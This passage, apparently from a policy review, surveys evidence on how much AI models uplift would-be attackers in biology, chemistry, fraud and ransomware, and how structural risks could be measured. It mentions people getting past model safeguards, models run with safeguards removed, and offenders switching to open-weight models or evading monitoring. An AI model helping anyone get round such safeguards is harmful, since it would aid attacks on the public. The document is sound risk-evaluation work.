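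The design was also weaker than Hong and colleagues' in some respects. Ten of the participants, who did most of the multiple-choice and short written work, alternated in a fixed order between working with and without models. They knew which condition they were in, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some used AI when they weren't supposed to. Such cheating would make the measured uplift too small, and trying harder when they had a model would make it too large.

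Models working alone usually score higher than novices using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models averaged 25.3%. The novices evidently rejected or failed to obtain many correct answers. Training novices to use models better might therefore increase uplift considerably, even if the models didn't improve.

Unlike Hong and colleagues' participants, these novices used models with their ordinary safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, and concluded that current safeguards hardly reduce this kind of misuse. That conclusion is stronger than the figure supports, because participants who never mentioned a refusal may not have encountered one. Using a model to answer a benchmark question is also different from asking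 it for help with an attack.

The pattern is similar in chemistry. DualChem is a set of 600 questions that chemists wrote for Scale AI in a partnership with a centre at NIST, the US standards agency. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that access to a model raised the scores of people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry from around 32% to around 48%. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error, so this result deserves less weight than those of the two biology studies.

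On DualChem, the average model scored about 50% by itself, and the best scored about 67%. Participants who had help from a model did about as well as the average model alone, which again suggests that much of the uplift came from copying the model's answers.

DualChem also tested whether models recognise risk. Models often recognised that a question had both legitimate and harmful uses, but usually still answered it. Sehwag told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that she had expected models to refuse more often when they saw high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship. Answering these questions isn't necessarily wrong, but the finding is a problem for any developer that relies on a model's judgement of risk to decide when it refuses.

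### Planning trials at Anthropic and Amazon

Developers have mostly run trials in which people write plans and experts grade them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one at Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

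The institute listed no such trial for OpenAI or five other developers, so it presumably left out OpenAI's 2024 study. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

A study with groups this small can detect only large effects. If scores within each group typically varied by 20 percentage points, two groups of nine would have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be statistically significant. A real gain of 10 points would usually go undetected.

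Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports two trials with a 2026 model. One asked people to write a virology protocol, and the other concerned a catastrophic biological scenario. In the virology trial, biologists with doctorates averaged 64% of the available marks with the model's help and 37% with only the internet. The first score is about 1.7 times the second, and the difference was statistically significant.

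The plans still had serious faults. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card's risk evaluations, people using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, experts judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Chance differences between small groups may explain why people made more errors with the newer Opus model than with the older one.

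Amazon's trial, which the threshold framework paper reports, was much larger. Its researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, all with limited training in the relevant science. Each received a fictional attacker's profile and budget and wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model, which Amazon had not yet released.

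One group in the trial planned with the model from the start. Another had only the internet, and a third planned with the internet on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The trial could measure how much the model helped people create a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. In at least one field, these effects were statistically significant and went in opposite directions, so measuring only one effect would have been misleading.

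Amazon's researchers found what they call material uplift only in the radiological field. The company then trained the model on examples of the problem and updated its content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

But the threshold was hard to reach. A measure had to show a statistically significant improvement for both creating and revising plans, after a correction that requires stronger evidence the more measures a study tests. It also had to rise by at least a tenth of its scale. If a model tripled the estimated chance that an attack would succeed, from 2% to 6%, the increase would not count because it is only 4 points on a 100-point scale.

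Vaccaro and colleagues argue that when the possible harm is severe, missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They therefore recommend larger trials and reporting results both with and without strict corrections. Their example threshold, a ratio of 5, would also miss an increase from 2% to 6%.

### Why laboratory results are weaker

Hong and colleagues' trial and Zhang and colleagues' study took place in the same year and used many of the same models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, so differences between models are unlikely to explain most of the gap. Differences in the tasks, the time available and the scoring methods are more likely explanations.

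If models supplied knowledge but not practical skill, that alone would not shrink the ratio of success with a model to success without one. Suppose a task requires both the right answer and the skill to carry it out, and only 10% of people have the skill. If models raise the chance of finding the right answer from 5% to 17%, the success rate rises from 0.5% to 1.7%. The second rate is still 3.4 times the first, which is above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval for finished work, so something else must have reduced the advantage.

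Time probably helped the internet group in the laboratory catch up. It had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so a participant who missed something could find it later. Much of the models' benefit may have been speed, which fits the model group's earlier success with cells and greater progress through the steps. The measured uplift then depends on the deadline, because a faster group may look far more capable near the start, but the slower one may have caught up by the end.

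A good source can also replace some of a model's help. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant in their long-form virology task the key scientific paper. Participants with models averaged 53.4%, slightly below the 58.2% average for those without. The comparison is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But the result is consistent with the idea that models help most when the main difficulty is finding the right information.

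Using the wrong material in a laboratory can also waste days, whereas a wrong answer on a benchmark loses only one mark. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, models frequently suggested incorrect materials. Participants with models submitted their first orders sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. Novices often couldn't spot the models' mistakes, though an expert might have.

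Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some physical skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped, while people with models became less convinced that the models were helping. This is another reason to distrust estimates that rely on people imagining the condition they didn't experience, as Anthropic's team exercises did.

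### Alarming text and usable help

A biosecurity specialist may find a chatbot's answer alarming, and the developer may reply that plausible text isn't enough to let anyone act. Amazon's trial shows why both could be right. In every field in the trial, experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, from 19% of it in biology to 69% in chemistry. But the model did not produce material uplift in either biology or chemistry.

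Expert-level text adds little to a determined person's ability to cause harm if they can find the same information elsewhere or can't use it. Specialists fill gaps and notice errors without effort, so an answer that would let a specialist do something dangerous may leave a novice stuck at the first unexpected problem.

The developer's reply also has limits. It is a claim about what people can do with the text, so it needs a trial to support it, and often only the developer can provide the unsafeguarded model for one. The reply is weaker still for well-resourced attackers, because they can employ people who understand the answers. Anthropic itself concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such attackers.

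The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied the same question for fraud without using human participants. Its paper *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 text-based models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The researchers wrote multi-step tasks for three kinds of offender: people without technical skills, people with them, and organised groups.

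The researchers scored each response against criteria they had developed with law-enforcement experts. Actionability meant whether someone could use the material directly in a fraud. Information access meant whether the model gathered or combined information better than a basic web search. On actionability, 88.5% of the responses got a low score, and on information access 67.5% did. Only about 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight.

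Almost all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. Models with intact safeguards consistently refused harmful requests, and larger or newer models were not generally more helpful to fraudsters. UK AISI concludes that the risk depends more on safety training than on capability.

That supports the defenders of refusals. But refusals account for many of the safeguarded models' low scores, so the study provides less evidence about how capable those models would be without safeguards. The study also supports the critics' point about substitution, because a fraudster who is refused by one model can download one of those that performed worst.

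UK AISI's method costs far less per test than recruiting people, so it can cover many models and scenarios. But no one in the study tried to defraud anyone, even in a simulation, so the study can't show how often the material would deceive a victim. It also covered only text, and a fraudster who impersonates a chief executive may gain much more from a cloned voice than from a well-written email.

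As with repeated attempts to get past refusals, a low success rate per response can still be enough for an offender. Of 20,000 responses, 5% (1,000) looked ready to use or unusually well informed, though an offender may need some experience to recognise a good one.

### How far the results reach

All of these trials face the complaint that their models are out of date by the time the results come out. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. The Mythos Preview trials used a current model, but they tested written plans by people with doctorates.

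Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using past trials to estimate how uplift changes with those scores. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worrying. The method needs many comparable trials, which do not exist yet. It also assumes that benchmark scores track what people can do, and the difference between the computer and laboratory results is a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

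An old result can still be useful as a rough minimum. If last year's models helped novices answer virology questions, this year's probably help them at least as much when the safeguards are the same. A finding of little uplift goes out of date much sooner than a finding of a lot, because newer models may help more. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique published on LessWrong, urges Anthropic to expand its evaluations with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

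Another criticism is that volunteers differ from real attackers. Hong and colleagues' participants earned an hourly wage and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. A real attacker might work for years, recruit a friend with laboratory training or pay for help. But many would-be attackers are less organised than a student who attends 39 sessions, and they would have to find the equipment and materials that the trial provided. It isn't clear whether using volunteers makes the estimate of uplift too high or too low.

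Trials can test people with different levels of expertise. So far, experienced biologists have taken part in trials of planning, while laboratory trials have concentrated on novices. This leaves a gap, because someone with a degree and some bench experience may benefit more from a model's advice than a beginner, who can't judge it, or a leading expert, who doesn't need it.

Small trials are especially likely to miss increases in rare successes, which matter most for catastrophic misuse. In the report's first worked example, a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. A trial would need roughly 840 people in each group to detect that increase with the statistical standard Hong and colleagues planned for. That is about 11 times as many participants as in their eight-week laboratory study.

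Counting errors or completed steps partly solves this problem. Suppose critical errors occur independently and any one of them is enough to ruin a plan. Reducing the average from 6.6 errors to 4.3, as in the comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, would raise the chance of an error-free plan about tenfold, from 0.14% to 1.4%. A group of 20 people would still have about a three in four chance of producing no error-free plan, so a study that counted only error-free plans would probably miss the improvement that an error count could show. Real errors aren't independent, so the tenfold figure is only an illustration.

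Finally, researchers cannot ethically test the real task. Amazon's participants wrote plans that nobody carried out, and experts had to guess whether they would work. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so no participant had to combine the tasks into a single working process. These restrictions were necessary, but they leave out difficulties that might stop an attacker, whether or not they had a model.

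Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measuring how similar safe tasks are to the dangerous one, then checking whether results on one safe task predict results on others that resemble the dangerous one about as closely. Their example standard requires the predictions to explain more than a quarter of the variation in new results, which could leave almost three-quarters unexplained. Researchers can run this check only between safe tasks, so they must still use judgement to decide how far results on the most realistic safe task apply to an actual attack.

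## Can structural risks be measured?

Critics say most of the harm depends on structural factors that uplift trials leave out, such as how many attackers there are, which other models they could use and how strong society's defences are. Unless these factors can be measured, the critics' claim is hard to check and governments can do little with it. Researchers have proposed several measurements, which produce results at very different times and suit different decisions.

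| Measurement | What it counts | When the result arrives | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic impact evaluation | Changes across a society, such as fraud losses | Months or years after release | Regulation and public spending |
| Marginal-risk analysis | Harm with a model compared with harm without it | Before release, if the evidence exists | Whether to publish a model's parameters |
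| Quantitative risk model | Expected damage a year | Before release, as an estimate | Where to set a risk threshold, and which defence to fund first |
| Monitoring | Incidents, complaints and suspicious use | Days to years after release | Whether to tighten safeguards or ban accounts |
| Access audit | Who can use a version with fewer safeguards, and under what rules | Before access begins, then at intervals | Whether to grant, limit or withdraw access |
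| Defence measures | Patching times, or the share of dangerous DNA orders that sellers catch | At any time | How long to delay a release, and which defences to require |

### From one model to a whole society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the AI system in isolation. Human interaction evaluation studies what happens when people use it. Systemic impact evaluation examines its effects on institutions, the economy and the rest of society. Some of these effects appear only at scale, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives political polarisation and changes in trust in public media as examples.

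For fraud, evaluations at the first layer would measure whether a model writes a convincing message, at the second how many people believe it, and at the third whether a country's victims lose more money. Refusal and capability tests belong to the first layer, and uplift trials belong to the second. Most of the risks that critics call structural belong to the third.

The third layer is the hardest to measure because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's check of phishing records after ChatGPT's release is a small example of such work. It shows whether the total changed, but not why. The risk models described below instead predict damage to society from capability scores.

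### Marginal risk, step by step

Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the essay on why safety is not a model property, helped to develop a six-step framework for judging how much risk open-weight models add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply it to the automated search for software flaws:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individual hackers, small groups or states could use a model to find flaws to exploit.
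2. **Describe the existing risk.** Skilled attackers already had automated tools for this. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Defenders can search for flaws with the same tools, pay outsiders to report them, and layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open-weight model. Closed models are easier to monitor, but a search for flaws is often legitimate, so monitoring might not identify the attackers.
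5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** Models may help them too. According to CSIS, AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws and produced 11 patches.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

The fourth step is the most likely to go out of date. Anterola and colleagues cite an automated system that has since found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. This is much stronger evidence of capability than anyone had in 2024, but the step also depends on whether malicious users have gained from open-weight models in particular.

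Kapoor and colleagues did find clear added harm when they applied the framework to sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already used open models to make vast numbers of these images. They could adapt the models to depict a specific person and easily remove the safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk, including the studies of cybersecurity and biosecurity. On their own, those four could not show that open models had made society less safe, though their findings may still be correct.

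The result depends heavily on what a new model is compared with. Suppose ten successive releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Each increase looks minor compared with the previous model, but together they add a full percentage point. A regulator would therefore want a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, as well as a current one.

### The expected damage from ransomware

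A quantitative risk model puts numbers on the whole path from attacker to damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them for different kinds of cyberattack. One covers ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack businesses with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. Without AI, the estimate is

10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

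| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | Published counts, narrowed by a chain of partly assumed percentages |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 75 to 500 | Judgement about how much work ten people can do |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | No range for the overall figure | Judgement on each stage, informed by reports on business defences |
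| Ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Industry surveys, and reports that about 30% of victims pay |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | An industry survey of businesses of similar size |

The recovery cost is the best-supported input. The number of gangs starts from an assumed 700 ransomware groups and individual attackers, and falls to 200, 80, 32 and 10 as the scenario narrows. Only the last two reductions use a published percentage directly.

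The estimate of the number of attempts is even weaker, because almost nobody records failed attacks. One of the estimates behind it starts from about 3.5 successful attacks per criminal a year and assumes that 10% of attempts succeed, which gives 350 attempts per gang. Replacing that 10% with the model's own success rate of 6.4% gives nearly 550, which is above the top of the plausible range.

Starting from successes instead of attempts would give 350 successful attacks a year by the ten gangs and about $280 million in damage. Outside records favour the lower estimate, which starts from attempts. Murray and colleagues scaled that estimate up to the whole ransomware trade and got about $600 million in ransoms a year, while the $280 million figure would scale up to about $1.7 billion. The analysis company Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024. The check is rough because it assumes that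 about 3,000 people work in the trade, but refusal scores can't be checked against outside records in any comparable way.

Estimates of AI's effect rest almost entirely on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated it for the ransomware scenario, discussed their differences and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five kinds of security specialist. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, where the estimates of yearly damage with the AI of autumn 2025 ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion. The human experts expected a larger increase than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

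A regulator with a limit of $500 million could not tell from that range whether ransomware had crossed it. This is a serious problem for proposals to set numerical limits using similar models, such as *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as working out which stage of an attack a defender should try to block first.

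The model assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders do not respond, and both assumptions matter for the dispute over refusals. Murray and colleagues suggest correcting the first by multiplying in the chance that an attacker gets access. That factor is similar to b in the formula for extra harm, so refusal and adversarial tests could help estimate it. But it would have to cover every AI model the attacker might use, and a test of one company's model covers only that model.

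Some structural risks don't fit this method. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), does not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that build up over time through a series of effects, such as disruption of the labour market. The gradual concentration of power would presumably be as difficult to measure, since it has no clear sequence of steps and no obvious price.

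### Records of harm after release

Incident records count harm that has happened, so researchers can use them to correct predictions that looked sound in a laboratory. Lukošiūtė and Swanda describe research on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause an AI system to misidentify them. More than 7,700 papers on the subject cite one study from 2013. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the sophisticated version of the technique to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

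Records can also show that a test measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument that some scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, because only the most gullible people reply. If that is right, a test of how convincingly a model writes would be a poor measure of the model's value to those scammers.

Most harm is never recorded, though. Anterola and colleagues report that the FBI's complaint centre received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with losses of $16.6 billion. They assume that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. The two dollar figures aren't directly comparable, since the larger one is global and includes spending on defence, but the difference is too large for complaints to be a reliable measure of total harm.

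The records also vary widely for reasons unrelated to AI. In the surveys that Murray and colleagues used, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose from $1.8 million in 2023 to more than $2.7 million in 2024, then fell to $1.5 million in 2025. A 20% increase caused by AI would be undetectable in figures that vary this much.

Usage data from AI companies arrives sooner and can be tied to a known model. But it is missing for open-weight models, where substitution matters most. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that once developers publish a model's parameters, they can't monitor how people use it or trace misuse back to its source. CSIS suggests that government agencies buying frontier systems should require incident reports and audit logs, which would at least provide data on one important group of users.

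Reported incidents can also rise because companies have become better at noticing them. Counting only disclosed incidents would therefore penalise the developers that look hardest for them.

### Who has access, and under what rules

An access audit doesn't have to wait for anyone to misuse a model. For a service open only to vetted customers, Anterola and colleagues say an auditor would need to examine:

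- how well identity checks work;
- how often users evade monitoring or get round safeguards;
- how often outsiders take over approved accounts;
- how well the developer protects the model's parameters;
- whether people can get access indirectly, through someone else.

Some of this is easy to test. An auditor could submit 200 applications under false identities. If the developer rejected all of them, the auditor could be about 95% confident that its checks accept fewer than 1.5% of such applications. Anterola and colleagues say safeguards would have to reduce exposure to that same level, but the test would not show that the developer had met this target, because an attacker could steal an approved account instead of applying for one.

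When the users are a developer's staff or government customers, the main questions are how many people can use a version with fewer safeguards, who can approve an exception, and who outside that group sees the logs. Before the dispute began, a 2025 audit of Claude Gov could have reported that Anthropic could not see the monitor's scores and that the company's two limits on use existed only in a contract.

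Audits measure a leader's opportunity to abuse a powerful system, not the intention to, so they can't show how likely abuse is. They also need someone with the authority to carry them out. Anterola and colleagues find that no existing body can compel such audits across companies and penalise unsupported claims. This is hardest when the customer is a government, because a private auditor has little power over a defence ministry. A court or legislature might have to carry out those audits.

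### How good the defences are

Patching times show how long a known flaw stays useful to attackers. Murray and colleagues cite a 2023 report by two British agencies, which found that criminals can usually exploit a flaw within a week of the patch's release, while about 10% of devices may remain unpatched after four months.

An average patching time would not show who loses most if a model sped up attackers, for example by cutting the time they need from seven days to one.

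| Owner installs the patch after | Days exposed before | Days exposed with faster attackers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1 | 7 | Sevenfold |
| 120 days | 113 | 119 | 5% |

The slow owner is always in far more danger, but the model adds the same six days of exposure to both owners. Those six days are nearly all of the quick owner's exposure, so a government that wanted to protect well-run systems might ask the developer to delay its release by a week or two after a major patch. The delay would do almost nothing for the slow owner, who needs to patch sooner.

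Evaluators could measure the screening of DNA orders by sending companies test orders for harmless sequences that ought to raise an alarm and counting how many the companies stop. As with refusals, an average can mislead. If companies with 80% of the market stop 95% of dangerous orders and the rest don't screen, the industry stops 76% of dangerous orders placed at random, but an attacker can choose a company that doesn't screen. The share of the market that doesn't screen therefore matters more than the success rate of the companies that do. CSIS reports that the US government's updated screening framework was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later.

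### Late, shared and outside a developer's control

Structural measures seem to fail all three conditions that defenders set for evidence about a release, because they come too late, can't be attributed to one model, and concern things a developer can't change.

Late results are a serious problem with incident records and studies of systemic impact, but not with access audits, patching times or DNA screening, which evaluators can measure today.

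The objection about attribution is stronger. If ransomware damage rose by 20% next year, no developer could tell from that figure whether to change its own model. Attackers can combine several models, and Tse and colleagues confirm that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to trace. Developers therefore need evidence about the individual model when deciding whether to release it, and structural measures can't replace that evidence.

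A developer also can't repair a water company's software, but it can take the state of that software into account when deciding whether to release a model. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, name societal resilience as one of four factors in setting release thresholds for open-weight models. The others are where people use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do. Under this approach, a developer might reasonably withhold a model until defenders had prepared for it. But an open-weight model reaches every country at once, so a threshold based on average resilience would leave the countries with the weakest defences exposed.

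Critics reply that developers aren't the only decision-makers. A health ministry choosing whether to pay for better disease surveillance needs to know how likely an attack is and how much the surveillance would reduce the damage, but not which model an attacker would use. Governments also have crime reports, intelligence and procurement records that developers lack. CSIS recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with security, defence, energy and health agencies on tests comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

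The reply succeeds as an argument for more evaluation by governments, but it is weaker as a criticism of developers, who still need to know whether their own model is safe to release. It also creates a risk, because a developer with poor safeguards could point to weak defences elsewhere and say the real problem is structural.

### Predictions that could separate the two positions

Both sides make claims about future misuse, so researchers could test them by recording forecasts and comparing them with what happens. The closest existing work seems to be Lukošiūtė and Swanda's phishing comparison, which was retrospective and covered only one crime.

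A better test would use common harms, such as fraud and ransomware, and records that AI companies don't control. Britain's government survey, for example, found that 43% of businesses had identified a cyber breach or attack in the previous year. Forecasters would publish their predictions for several countries and kinds of harm before the figures came out. All of them would see the past trend, but each group would have different additional evidence:

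- nothing except the trend;
- refusal scores and adversarial test results;
- capability scores and uplift results;
- structural indicators, such as patching times and how far open-weight models lag behind.

Each kind of evidence would be judged only by how much it improves forecasts over the trend alone. Another group of forecasters, given all the evidence, could show whether refusal scores improve forecasts that already use the structural indicators, and vice versa.

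Defenders and critics disagree most sharply about what happens when one company tightens its safeguards. Both would expect that company's model to appear in fewer cases. Defenders should also expect the total to fall, while critics should expect most offenders to move elsewhere. Suppose there are 1,000 fraud cases a month, 100 of them involve one model, and new safeguards make it refuse to help in half of those. If nobody switches, the total falls to 950. If 80% of the refused offenders get equal help elsewhere, it falls only to 990.

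That difference would be hard to detect. If the monthly total typically varies by 10% for other reasons, reliably detecting a fall from 1,000 to 950 would take about five years of data before the change and five years after. Researchers would have to pool many such changes across companies and countries, or persuade investigators to record which AI tools offenders used and whether they had first tried another. Investigators' records are the more promising option because they would show substitution directly.

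Forecasts can also alter what they predict. If a warning about slow patching leads companies to patch faster, attacks may fall and the warning will look mistaken. Forecasters would therefore have to predict what would happen both with and without a response, and someone would have to record which response followed.

This approach can't settle the argument about catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.25% in a scenario where AI helps non-experts make a virus. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no such epidemic would be 97% at the lower risk and 88% at the higher one, so a decade without one would barely help show which estimate was closer to the truth. Forecasters could instead predict early signs, such as suspicious orders for synthetic DNA, though a rise in those might only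 mean that more companies had started checking orders.
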